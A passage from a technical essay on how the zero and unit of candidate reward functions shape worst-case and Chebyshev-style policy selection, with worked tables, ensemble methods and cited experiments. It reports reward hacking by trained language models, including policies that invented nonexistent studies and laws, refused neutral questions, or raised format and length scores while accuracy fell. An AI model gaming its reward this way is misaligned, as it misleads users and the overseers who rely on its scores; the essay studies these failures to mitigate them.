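and the rest of the Chebyshev rule stays the same.

Suppose a developer must choose between assistants that give detailed, medium-length or brief answers. Candidate reward R1 gives higher scores to detailed answers, and R2 gives higher scores to brief ones. Regret is best_i − value_i, the shortfall without the division. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

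| Policy | Values under R1, R2 | Lowest value | Lowest value after adding 10 to R2 | Largest regret | Largest normalized shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10, 2 | 2 | **10** | **3** | 1 |
| Medium | 6, 4 | **4** | 6 | 4 | **0.4** |
| Brief | 0, 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Adding 10 to every R2 score leaves R2's preferences unchanged, but choosing by lowest value now selects the detailed policy instead of the medium one. Regret depends on the unit but not on the zero. If all R2 scores double, the detailed policy's largest regret rises to 6 while the medium policy's stays at 4, so the medium policy wins. Neither change affects which policy the normalized shortfall selects.

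All these rules have the form

maximize over policies: the minimum over i of (value_i − zero_i) / unit_i.

The plain minimum uses 0 as the zero and 1 as the unit for every candidate. Regret uses best_i as the zero and keeps 1 as the unit. The Chebyshev rule also uses best_i as the zero, but its unit is (best_i − nadir_i) / w_i, so its weights change the unit.

### A reference behavior as the zero

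*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. In its example, a designer tests a robot on maps of dirt and grass and forgets that it may meet lava. Candidate rewards that produce the same behavior on the test maps are equally likely, whatever value they give to lava. The method samples candidates from this distribution, and on a new map the robot follows the trajectory with the best worst-case score across the sample.

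Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of a trajectory's features, such as the number of grass cells. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the features by a constant on the designer's maps does not change which candidates are likely. The evidence therefore cannot determine where zero is, but the robot's choice depends on it. If all the features are zero for one of two actions, that action scores 0 under every candidate, and the robot picks it unless the other action is better under all of them.

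The same thing happens with the three assistants. If the brief policy is the zero, the detailed policy scores 10 and −3, the medium policy scores 6 and −1, and the brief policy wins with 0. If the medium policy is the zero, it wins. A Pareto-optimal reference always wins, so choosing one as the zero amounts to choosing the default behavior. This is because a policy can score above 0 only by beating the reference under every candidate.

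Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three references:

- The initial state has a value of 0 under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree.
- The average features from the designer's maps have a value of 0, so the robot tends to repeat the kind of behavior that the designer's reward produced there.
- Each candidate has its own constant, c_i = log of the sum of exp(value_i) over all trajectories. (With continuous trajectories, an integral replaces the sum.)

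The constant c_i is a smoothed version of the ideal value. With N possible trajectories, it lies between best_i and best_i + log N. For the three assistants, the constants are 10.02 and 5.35, close to the best values of 10 and 5. The detailed policy therefore wins, as it does under regret. With very many trajectories, c_i can be well above best_i, and it also depends on how many trajectories are nearly as good as the best one.

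None of these references involves dividing by a range. Each sampled candidate is included once, without a Chebyshev weight. If one candidate's own weights are twice as large as another's, its losses count twice as much, so the scale depends on the sampling.

The robot can also take the minimum at every step instead of once for the whole trajectory. Suppose a two-step trajectory earns 3 and then −1 under one candidate, and −1 and then 3 under another. Both totals are 2, so the worst case for the whole trajectory is 2. Taking the minimum at each step gives −1 twice, for a total of −2. The stepwise rule is more cautious because a different candidate can be the worst at each step. It also doesn't directly use the ideal and nadir points, which describe whole policies. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the same options of taking a worst case per state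 or per trajectory, or comparing with the reward of baseline features.

A reference works in the same way when the candidates form a continuous set. Eisenstein and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2023) for optimizing against the worst reward in a set calculated from the comparison data. For a simple version, let θ be the weights on the features φ of a response, and suppose θ can lie anywhere within a distance d of the estimate θ̂. With reference features v, the worst-case score is

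θ̂ · (φ − v) − d × (length of φ − v).

The first term is the estimated advantage over the reference, and the second is a penalty that grows with distance from it. Moving v changes which responses avoid the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues object that sets of this kind cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons, and not the uncertainty in what the network learned during pretraining (its initial training on general text).

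### The minimum over an ensemble of reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and treat each as a candidate. They do this to prevent overoptimization, in which a policy's score under a learned reward keeps rising while people would judge its responses to be worse.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. The worst-case rule gives each response the lowest of its five raw scores, so each model's zero is whatever its training run produced. The shared data and pretrained network may keep the five zeros close together, but the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure this.

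Coste and colleagues measured overoptimization without new human judgments by using a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label the comparisons, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then optimized responses with best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, here with n up to 12,500. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model itself, often with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

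With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Optimizing the ensemble's minimum led to no overoptimization, but optimizing its mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, a penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization of the minimum, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

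Much of the gain in best-of-n sampling came from using an ensemble, rather than from the rule for combining its rewards. With noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, taking the minimum reward won 58.3% of comparisons against single-model results and taking the mean won 57.8%, a difference within the reported spread. The rule mattered more with PPO, where the minimum won 57.9% and the mean 50.8% for the smallest reward models.

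Eisenstein and colleagues instead give the ensemble a common zero. During training, they add a small penalty on

(r(x, y_1) + r(x, y_2))²

for each compared pair. Adding a constant to both scores changes this sum but not their difference, so the penalty can fix the zero without changing the preference. With one pair per prompt, it pulls the midpoint of the two scores toward 0. With several pairs, it pulls the average midpoint toward 0. The zero is then roughly the score of a typical response in the training data, much like the average-features reference in *Inverse Reward Design*. The penalty does not set a unit, which still comes from the Bradley-Terry odds. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free constant and need no adjustment.

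Eisenstein and colleagues found that, even with a common zero, the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. They used human preference data and ensembles of five reward models, some of which differed in their pretraining seed. Coste and colleagues used different data, models and evaluations, and neither group compared ensembles with and without aligned zeros, so the two results do not show whether aligning the zeros helps.

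A common zero also cannot correct an error that every ensemble member shares, because if all five scores are too high, the lowest is too high as well. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimizing for summary quality made summaries too long, and every member of the ensemble gave higher scores for the extra length.

### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

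Coste and colleagues also tested a rule that subtracts a multiple λ of the variance across the ensemble from the mean. This rule depends on the zeros too. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 2, and another scores both 1. The scores differ only on the second response, so only that response is penalized. Adding 1 to both of the second model's scores moves the penalty to the first response, although it doesn't change how either model ranks the two.

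Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They replace the single score of a response with a probability distribution over possible scores r. An imaginary adversary may shift this distribution toward lower scores but pays a cost, β times a measure of how far it moves the distribution. The response's worst-case score is then

−β log (average of exp(−r/β)).

The result approaches the mean as β grows, because a larger β penalizes the adversary's changes more heavily, and it approaches the minimum as β falls toward 0. If the distribution is normal, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ must equal 1/(2β).

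Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance / (2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a score below −2, even though none of the ten models scores lower than −2. Hahami and colleagues note that this is too pessimistic but still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, where the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. With five models, the variance estimate itself has a relative error of about 71%.

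Under this formula, multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c and then multiplying the result by c. Doubling the ten scores at β = 1 therefore lowers the result from −0.46 to −2.39, which is twice the result for the original scores at β = 0.5. The response's score drops this much even though each model still ranks the responses in the same order. Rescaling all the models by the same factor does not change which response a pure mean or minimum chooses, but it makes every rule between them more or less cautious. In the variance rule, the mean grows by a factor of c and the variance by c², so a λ tuned for one set of reward models may be wrong for another.

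For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β in their derivation for the adversary and for the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, but they note that the two values need not match. With a shared β, a larger unit makes the method more cautious about rewards and also weakens the pull toward the original model.

Adding the same constant to all the models' scores for a prompt shifts the formula's result equally for every response, so the choice doesn't change. Constants that differ between models look like disagreement. If the models otherwise agree, the choice still doesn't change, because every response loses the same amount. If the models also disagree about the responses, the constants can change which response wins, as in the example with two models.

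A candidate's probability shifts the zero of its scores, unlike a Chebyshev weight, which changes their unit. A candidate with probability p and score r contributes p × exp(−r/β), which equals exp(−(r + β log(1/p))/β). A low probability therefore has the same effect as adding β log(1/p) to each of the candidate's scores. As β approaches 0, this shift disappears, and even a very improbable candidate can determine the result.

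### Subtracting each candidate's best value

Minimizing the largest regret sets a zero without a reference behavior, because adding a constant to a candidate's scores shifts best_i by the same amount and leaves the regret unchanged. Finding best_i requires an extra optimization for each candidate. The method needs no nadir point, but it treats one unit of regret as equally bad under every candidate.

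Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a smoothed version of this rule for several goals that all matter at once, not for rival candidates. With weights w_i and a smoothing parameter μ, they minimize

μ log (sum over i of exp(w_i (best_i + ι − value_i) / μ)).

As μ approaches 0, this becomes the largest weighted regret. The small constant ι turns the ideal point into a utopian point. The smoothing has the same form as the adversary's formula, so μ also depends on the unit of the rewards.

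Li and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, but the rewards' totals can still have different ranges. Over 100 steps, one total might vary from 40 to 50 across the Pareto-optimal policies and another from 0 to 100. With equal weights, the regret on the first is at most 10 for these policies, so it will seldom decide the result.

They define best_i over safe policies only, meaning those that keep certain costs below fixed limits, so an unsafe policy with a very high reward cannot raise the ideal value. This restriction can also change which policies are Pareto-optimal, because a safe policy dominated only by unsafe ones becomes Pareto-optimal once those are excluded. The best safe values are unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates them while it learns. If it is given one strictly safe policy and that policy's costs, every policy it tries is safe with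 high probability. Its distance from the optimal score shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes.

The set of attainable values is convex here because a policy may choose actions at random. Randomizing can also lower the largest regret. If the developer uses the detailed assistant for a random half of the conversations and the medium one for the other half, the average values are 8 and 3. The largest regret is then 2, compared with 3 for the best single assistant. Li and colleagues prove that, with positive weights, all policies with the lowest smoothed score have the same value on every objective, so choosing among them does not affect the trade-off.

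### Running estimates of the best and worst returns

Two methods from 2026 divide by an estimated range while a policy is still learning. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, rescale the return R_i on each objective to

(R_i − lowest return so far) / (highest return so far − lowest return so far + a small constant).

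They then measure shortfalls from a fixed utopian value ζ, set slightly above 1. The highest return so far serves as the ideal value, but the lowest is a poor substitute for the nadir value because it probably comes from an early, barely trained policy that later ones dominate. The dominated design F set the worst feasible values for the machine part in much the same way. The lowest return so far can never rise, so one very bad episode can stretch the range for the rest of training.

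The value of ζ matters only if the weights differ, as with any ideal point that is off by the same fraction of every range. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first weighted shortfall is at least 0.8(ζ − 1) and the others are at most 0.1ζ. Once ζ exceeds about 1.14, the first is always the largest, so without smoothing the other two objectives have no effect on the rule's choice.

The experiments in *GraphAllocBench* use the best reward found so far as the ideal value and 0 as the nadir value, since none of the objectives can be negative. Zero may be much worse than any Pareto-optimal value. If an objective varies only from 8 to 10 on the Pareto front, its normalized shortfall there never exceeds 0.2, while another objective's may reach 1.

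A moving ideal value also changes the reward for behavior that has stayed the same. If the best value so far rises from 4 to 8, the shortfall of a policy with a value of 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. *GraphAllocBench* acknowledges that this may destabilize training but reports that the policy eventually learns well over many steps. It does not compare this normalization with any other.

The table sets out the conventions of all these methods in the form (value_i − zero_i) / unit_i.

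| Method | Zero | Unit | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Initial state, average training features or smoothed best value | Left to the sampled rewards | None |
| Coste and colleagues, minimum | Left to training | Bradley-Terry odds | None |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, minimum | Typical response in the training data | Bradley-Terry odds | None |
| Hahami and colleagues | Left to the reward models | Left to the reward models, but its size relative to β matters | Probabilities, which shift the zero |
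| Li and colleagues | Best safe value plus a constant | Left as given, with rewards from 0 to 1 per step | Set by the user |
| Murillo-González and colleagues | Slightly above the best return so far | Best minus worst return so far | Set by the user |
| *GraphAllocBench* | Best reward so far | Best reward so far minus 0 | Set by the user |

### Experiments that varied the zero

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their three references in a preliminary test on small grid maps, taking the minimum either per step or per trajectory. The choice of reference made a substantial difference, and the average features from the designer's maps worked best as the zero. They attribute this to the similarity of the old and new maps, which usually let the robot find a route like those on the old maps even with lava present. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

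Taking the minimum at each step made an even larger difference and was much more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a stepwise minimum needs only one sampled candidate that penalizes lava, while a minimum over the whole trajectory needs a single sampled candidate that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

In the main experiment, lava covered 5% of the new maps. The cautious robot entered it less often than one that followed the designer's reward literally, even when no feature identified lava directly. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

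Murillo-González and colleagues varied ζ in a task where a robot searches for objects, limits its exposure and explores the area. They ran five random seeds for each of eight sets of weights. The table gives the average hypervolume over the eight sets and, for weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the return on the first objective.

| Utopian value ζ | Average hypervolume | First objective with a weight of 0.8 |
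|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.293 | 45.2 |
| 1.01 | 0.273 | 49.0 |
| Default | 0.291 | 43.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.280 | 47.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.274 | 42.9 |
| 5.0 | 0.269 | 41.8 |

The hypervolume hardly changes, but this may not mean that the method tolerates a badly placed utopian point. A strict Chebyshev rule would depend only on the first objective at ζ = 1.5 and ζ = 5, so that objective's return should be highest there. It is lowest there, though the differences are within the variation between seeds. The weights also have little visible effect. At the default ζ, the first objective reaches 49.5 with a weight of 0.1 and 43.7 with a weight of 0.8.

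The training procedure probably explains this. In every batch, Murillo-González and colleagues rescale each objective's advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then compute one gradient per objective, remove the parts that conflict, and update the policy with the sum. They use the Chebyshev weighting in the loss that trains the value estimates, but not in this sum. The batch standard deviation therefore sets the scale for the policy, and the test is only weak evidence of how an error in ζ would affect a policy that directly minimized the Chebyshev score.

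## Which lessons carry over to learned rewards, and which do not?

An error in a range changes the chosen policy just as it changes a chosen design, because the Chebyshev formula doesn't depend on where the objectives come from. In engineering, the ideal point is usually easier to estimate than the nadir point, but with learned rewards a developer has to distrust the ideal point. Finding the best value of a learned reward requires optimizing that reward hard, and its errors tend to be largest under hard optimization.

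### Range errors still act as weights

The proof that a range error acts as a hidden weight holds for any set of options, so it also covers policies scored under candidate rewards.

The same algebra can cancel a weight that a developer intended. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories. They doubled the reward for correct verdicts if most of the model's verdicts were correct whichever story came first. But the bonus applied to all the correct verdicts in a group or to none, and training divided each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, so the bonus cancelled almost exactly.

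A learned objective can also be a mixture of the true objectives. Normalization cancels a change of unit or zero, but it doesn't generally undo a mixture. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study people who compare two behaviors and may answer that neither is better, because each is good at something different. They prove that, in their model of such answers, comparisons determine the sum of the objectives but not the size of the conflict between them. With two objectives, each learned objective might be 75% the matching true objective and 25% the other. Weighting the learned objectives 0.8 and 0.2 in a sum is then equivalent to weighting the true ones 0.65 and 0.35. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the comparisons equally well, and they can have different ideal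 and nadir points.

### A reward that hardly varies

Dividing by a very short range is risky for learned rewards even when the range is correct. Suppose four policies have the following values, and R1 varies by only 0.01. In the fourth column, the reward model underrates policy 2 on R1 by 0.005.

| Policy | True values under R1, R2 | Largest normalized shortfall | The same, with the model error | Largest shortfall without division |
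|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.6 | **0.4** | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.503, 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.7** | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.500, 1 | 1 | 1 | **0.01** |

The error is half of R1's range, so it adds 0.5 to policy 2's normalized shortfall on R1, and policy 3 wins instead. If the shortfalls are not divided by the ranges, R1 has almost no influence and policy 4 wins, although it is the worst of the four under R1.

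The closest evidence comes from GRPO, a training algorithm that generates several responses to a prompt and divides their reward differences by the standard deviation within the group. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if seven of eight responses have the same reward and the eighth has a slightly higher one, the eighth gets a training signal of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, halving this standard deviation quadruples the minimum variance of the training update.

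*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as a true value plus noise. If the true values are spread evenly over a range of 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, only a quarter of the variance in the scores comes from the true values. In the paper's experiments, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing test. The division made little difference on math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

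These results apply only partly to the Chebyshev range. GRPO compares responses to one prompt, while a policy's value is an average over many prompts. Averaging largely cancels random errors, but not an error that a reward model repeats for a whole type of response. The 0.005 in the example therefore has to be a systematic error of this kind.

Ignoring a nearly constant reward can be reasonable. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge adds nothing to the ranking of responses to a problem if it gives them all the same score. In Bradley-Terry units, a difference of 0.01 means people prefer the better response 50.25% of the time. If that figure is accurate, people are almost indifferent, and dividing the reward by its range discards this information.

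### Optimizing each reward separately

A developer can train one policy for each candidate reward and score every policy under all the candidates. This produces a payoff table, which can miss the nadir point for the same reason as in engineering. Policies can choose at random, so their attainable values form a convex set, but the table can still miss the nadir point. In the machine-part example, no random mixture of A, B and C matches D on both cost and noise, so D still sets the nadir value for weight. It is still unknown how often this happens with learned rewards, and the random linear problems that Isermann and Steuer tested are only a rough guide.

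Near-ties probably make the payoff table less reliable for learned rewards. Many policies may score almost the same under R1 but very differently under R2, and the random seed can determine which one training produces. The lexicographic tie-break needs exact optima, which training doesn't provide. A penalty for moving away from the starting model breaks ties in favor of policies close to that model, regardless of their scores under the other candidate rewards. The resulting policy may be dominated, which can make a reward's estimated range too wide.

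### Adding a candidate reward

The set of candidates also determines the scale, just as adding noise as a third objective in the machine-part example changes the nadir values of weight and cost from (5, 4) to (9, 6). The table shows this change of scale separately from the direct effect of the noise objective.

| Design | Weight and cost, ranges 5 and 4 | All three, ranges 5, 4 and 6 | All three, ranges 9, 6 and 6 |
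|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | **0.556** |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| D | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| E | **0.875** | **0.875** | 0.583 |

If the old ranges stay fixed, E wins with or without noise. B wins only after the ranges for weight and cost grow, so the switch from E to B is due entirely to the change of scale.

Adding a candidate reward can lengthen the existing candidates' ranges but never shorten them. Their best values don't change. Suppose a policy determines one of the old nadir values. Among all policies with the same values under the old candidates, the one that is best under the new candidate is Pareto-optimal for the larger set of candidates, so the nadir value can't rise.

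This matters more for learned rewards, because a project usually sets an engineer's objectives, while a developer can add another candidate reward by sampling or by training another model. An improbable candidate affects the ranges as much as a likely one.

Adding an exact copy of a candidate reward has no effect on Chebyshev scalarization, but it doubles that reward's weight in a weighted sum. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) gives a formula for partial overlap. If two normalized rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the effective weights on their uncorrelated components are about 0.80 and 0.54, so the intended ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 1.5 to 1. The paper's correction removes the double counting, but it can give a reward a negative weight. On a math task with two nearly identical rewards, the correction drove down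 the reward with the smaller weight.

Near-identical reward models cause a different problem for Chebyshev scalarization. If the only two candidates agree almost perfectly, their Pareto-optimal policies are all nearly equally good, and each model's range from nadir to ideal is about as small as the disagreement. Normalizing by these ranges stretches that disagreement to the full scale. Reward models that differ only in their random seed may come close to this. Adding a clearly different candidate widens the ranges and makes the disagreement between the near-identical models unimportant.

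### The best score is no longer the easy part

Suppose two rewards have true values between 0 and 1, and the front is v1 + v2 = 1. With equal weights, the correct choice is (0.5, 0.5). Now suppose that a policy trained only on the first reward finds a flaw in the reward model and scores 3. The developer uses 3 as the best value, so the first range is also 3. The method then equalizes

(3 − v1) / 3 = 1 − v2 = v1,

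which gives v1 = 0.75 and v2 = 0.25. The rule favors the reward that is easier to exploit, because every honest policy now seems to fall far short of its best value. More generally, if the inflated best score is 1 + b, then v1 = (1 + b) / (2 + b).

The table shows the chosen value of v1 under three rules:

| Rule | True best score of 1 | Inflated to 1.2 | Inflated to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
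| Smallest largest regret | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Smallest largest normalized shortfall | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Dividing by the range reduces the harm because the longer range lowers the first reward's weight. The plain minimum is unaffected because it doesn't use the best score, but it still depends on each reward's arbitrary zero.

The example assumes that the inflation affects only the policy trained on the first reward. If the first reward's model instead tripled every policy's score, or added 2 to each, normalization would cancel the error. The harm comes from errors that grow towards the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines such errors by reversing a reward's scores for only the best or only the worst responses. With the best responses reversed, results could look acceptable at first, but the win rate collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting model.

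Even random errors inflate the best score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives how much the best-measured of K candidates overstates its true value on average, apart from any error that all the candidates share:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here h² is the share of the measured variance that is real, σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With h² = 0.8 and σ = 1, the overstatement is about 0.50 for 100 candidates and 0.77 for 10,000. In engineering, a longer search brings the best value found closer to the ideal value, but with a learned reward it also finds more of the model's errors.

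Systematic errors have no such limit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a model is accurate and calibrated on randomized data and passes a test on separate data. The model predicts a result close to the true optimum for the choice it recommends, but the actual result is zero.

### How far optimization inflates learned scores

The most direct measurements come from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, against small reward models from the same families. Two larger reward models served as the reference for true quality. They measured all scores in standard deviations of the starting policies' outputs, then calculated the share of the learned gain that the reference didn't support:

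1 − (gain in reference score / gain in learned score).

After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%. The learned gain was therefore 1.7 to 2.9 times the reference gain, so the example's inflation from 1 to 3 is near the top of the measured range. In one run, the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The reference score mostly levelled off while the learned score kept rising.

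Inflation does less harm when it is equal across rewards. Developers usually start from one policy, and for each policy tested, the unsupported shares with the two reward models were close. They were 41% and 43% for the Qwen policy, and 61% and 66% for the Llama policy. If the two true ranges are equal and both nadir values are 0, the chosen values have the same ratio as the inflated best scores, so the Llama policy's figures would move the choice only from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.53, 0.47). But Wang and colleagues deliberately matched the accuracy of these two reward models and trained them on data from the same pool. Candidate rewards that express different views of what people want could differ much more in how easy they are to exploit.

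The optimized policies also behaved badly in different ways. Those trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the Llama reward model did not answer 67% to 98% of neutral factual questions. In a payoff table built from such policies, the ideal values would come from behavior that nobody wants, and the nadir values could come from the same policies.

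Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to this problem. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that write out their reasoning were more accurate than judges that only give a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from a larger reference judge. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's reference rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Each judge's ratings are on their own scale, so we can't tell from these figures how far the learned score was inflated.

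### What the developer can't measure

An engineer can weigh the machine part and compare B with E in pounds before choosing, which can reveal a badly scaled objective. A developer can read responses from several policies, but no measurement shows directly which candidate reward is right. People reading the responses may also miss errors that a policy has learned to make, such as a convincing description of a study that doesn't exist. Each new point on the front may require another training run, so developers are likely to see less of the front than an engineer with a fast simulation.

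### Limits on moving away from the starting model

Developers often limit how far training may move a policy from its starting model, usually measured by KL divergence. Restricting a model to a fraction q of its usual responses, in their original proportions, produces a KL divergence of log(1/q). Keeping the best half, for example, produces a divergence of about 0.69.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy with a KL limit of K can gain at most σ√(2K), which is σ for K = 0.5 and 2σ for K = 2. The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt, loosening the limit further can't raise the ceiling on the true reward. But Wahi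 (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the best learned score never falls as the limit loosens. A loose limit can therefore inflate the ideal value.

For two independent rewards, this normal model gives ranges of σ_1√(2K) and σ_2√(2K). Loosening the limit lengthens both ranges by the same factor and leaves the equal-weight choice at the same fraction of each. If the rewards have correlation ρ, each range is multiplied by 1 − ρ. For near-copies with a correlation of 0.95, each range is only 5% of the possible gain.

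The ranges no longer change together if one reward has a maximum. Suppose the first reward is the share of responses that pass a safety check, which the starting model passes 90% of the time, and the second is an independent, normally distributed style score. Passing every time requires a KL divergence of 0.105, and the rest of the limit K can be used to improve style. Requiring a perfect pass rate lowers the best style score by 0.11σ when K = 0.5, but by only 0.05σ when K = 2. The pass-rate range stays at 0.1 while the style range falls by about half, so raising K from 0.5 to 2 roughly doubles the weight on style.

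A tight limit on how far the policy moves doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. In a legal reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the learned reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. The accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, but they suggest that a policy can exploit a flaw in the reward without moving far from its starting point.

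### Estimates that move during training

An evolutionary algorithm can save its designs and rescore them once it has better estimates of each objective's range. Developers can also save earlier versions of a policy, but the scale used in training has already shaped those versions. Correcting the scale afterwards changes which saved version scores best, but it doesn't produce the policy that training with the correct scale would have produced.

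Changing the objective can still help. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems, giving the rewards for accuracy, format and length equal, fixed weights. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because format and length were easier to improve. Their alternative periodically raises the weights of rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving.

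A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.9% accuracy on three math benchmarks before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights, and 60.7% after training with changing weights. But the average of the accuracy, format and length scores was higher with fixed weights, at 75.4 against 66.8. The changing weights produced the more useful model by departing from the stated equal weights, so a developer who wants the stated weights to determine the result can't count this as a success of normalization.

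Chebyshev scalarization is usually chosen over a weighted sum because it can reach non-convex parts of the Pareto front. That reason is also weaker here, because the front has no such parts when policies can randomize. Training is also unstable because which objective has the maximum keeps changing. In Murillo-González and colleagues' robot search task, with running normalization, plain Chebyshev scalarization reached a hypervolume of 0.122, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum. Their smoothed method reached 0.291, but it also changed other parts of training.

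### What developers can do about it

One response is to reduce the inflation. Wang and colleagues checked some responses during training, replacing the learned score with the reference score and subtracting a penalty when the learned score was much too high. With the expected penalty held constant, frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Raising the share of checked responses from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points. However, this method needs a more reliable reward model, and a developer who had one for the question in dispute would have less need for several candidates.

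Measuring every reward on a fixed set of reference policies avoids the search for an ideal value. Each reward's scale stays the same during training and when another candidate is added. In the example with the inflated score, setting the zero at 0 and the unit at 1 for both rewards gives (0.5, 0.5) again. But the scale may be a poor guide to behavior that the reference policies rarely or never show. If the starting model avoids leaking private data in 99.9% of its responses, the standard deviation of that reward is about 0.03, and a policy that always leaks data scores about 32 standard deviations below average. This reward would outweigh almost every other reward only because the starting model rarely leaks data.

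A floor on the ranges protects against nearly constant rewards. With a floor of 0.02 in the four-policy example, policy 3 wins with or without the model error. But the floor also halves R1's weight, and without the error, policy 2 would have won under the true range. The floor therefore acts as an implicit weight, and its effect depends on the reward's unit. It is at least interpretable in Bradley-Terry units, where a floor of 0.2 treats a 55% preference as the smallest difference worth the full scale. A floor gives too little weight to small differences that matter greatly, as with a rare but serious harm.

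Delayed normalization is less promising for learned rewards. It helps an evolutionary search because the early estimates are the worst. With learned rewards, the unsupported share of the learned gain can grow during training, so a late estimate of the ideal value may be worse than an early one. But an early estimate may set the ideal value too low, because the policy has not yet learned what it can achieve. A delay could still keep very poor early policies out of the nadir estimate.

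Developers can also report the choice under several plausible ranges. If the first reward's true best score could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the rule chooses v1 between 0.5 and 0.75. Rescoring saved policies takes little computation, and if the same policy wins under every range, the uncertainty about the ranges doesn't affect which saved policy is chosen. But policies trained under one scale may not include the best choice under another. With three rewards and two plausible ranges for each, training a separate policy for every combination takes eight runs. If the results differ, someone still has to choose between them, and can pick the ranges that give the answer they prefer.
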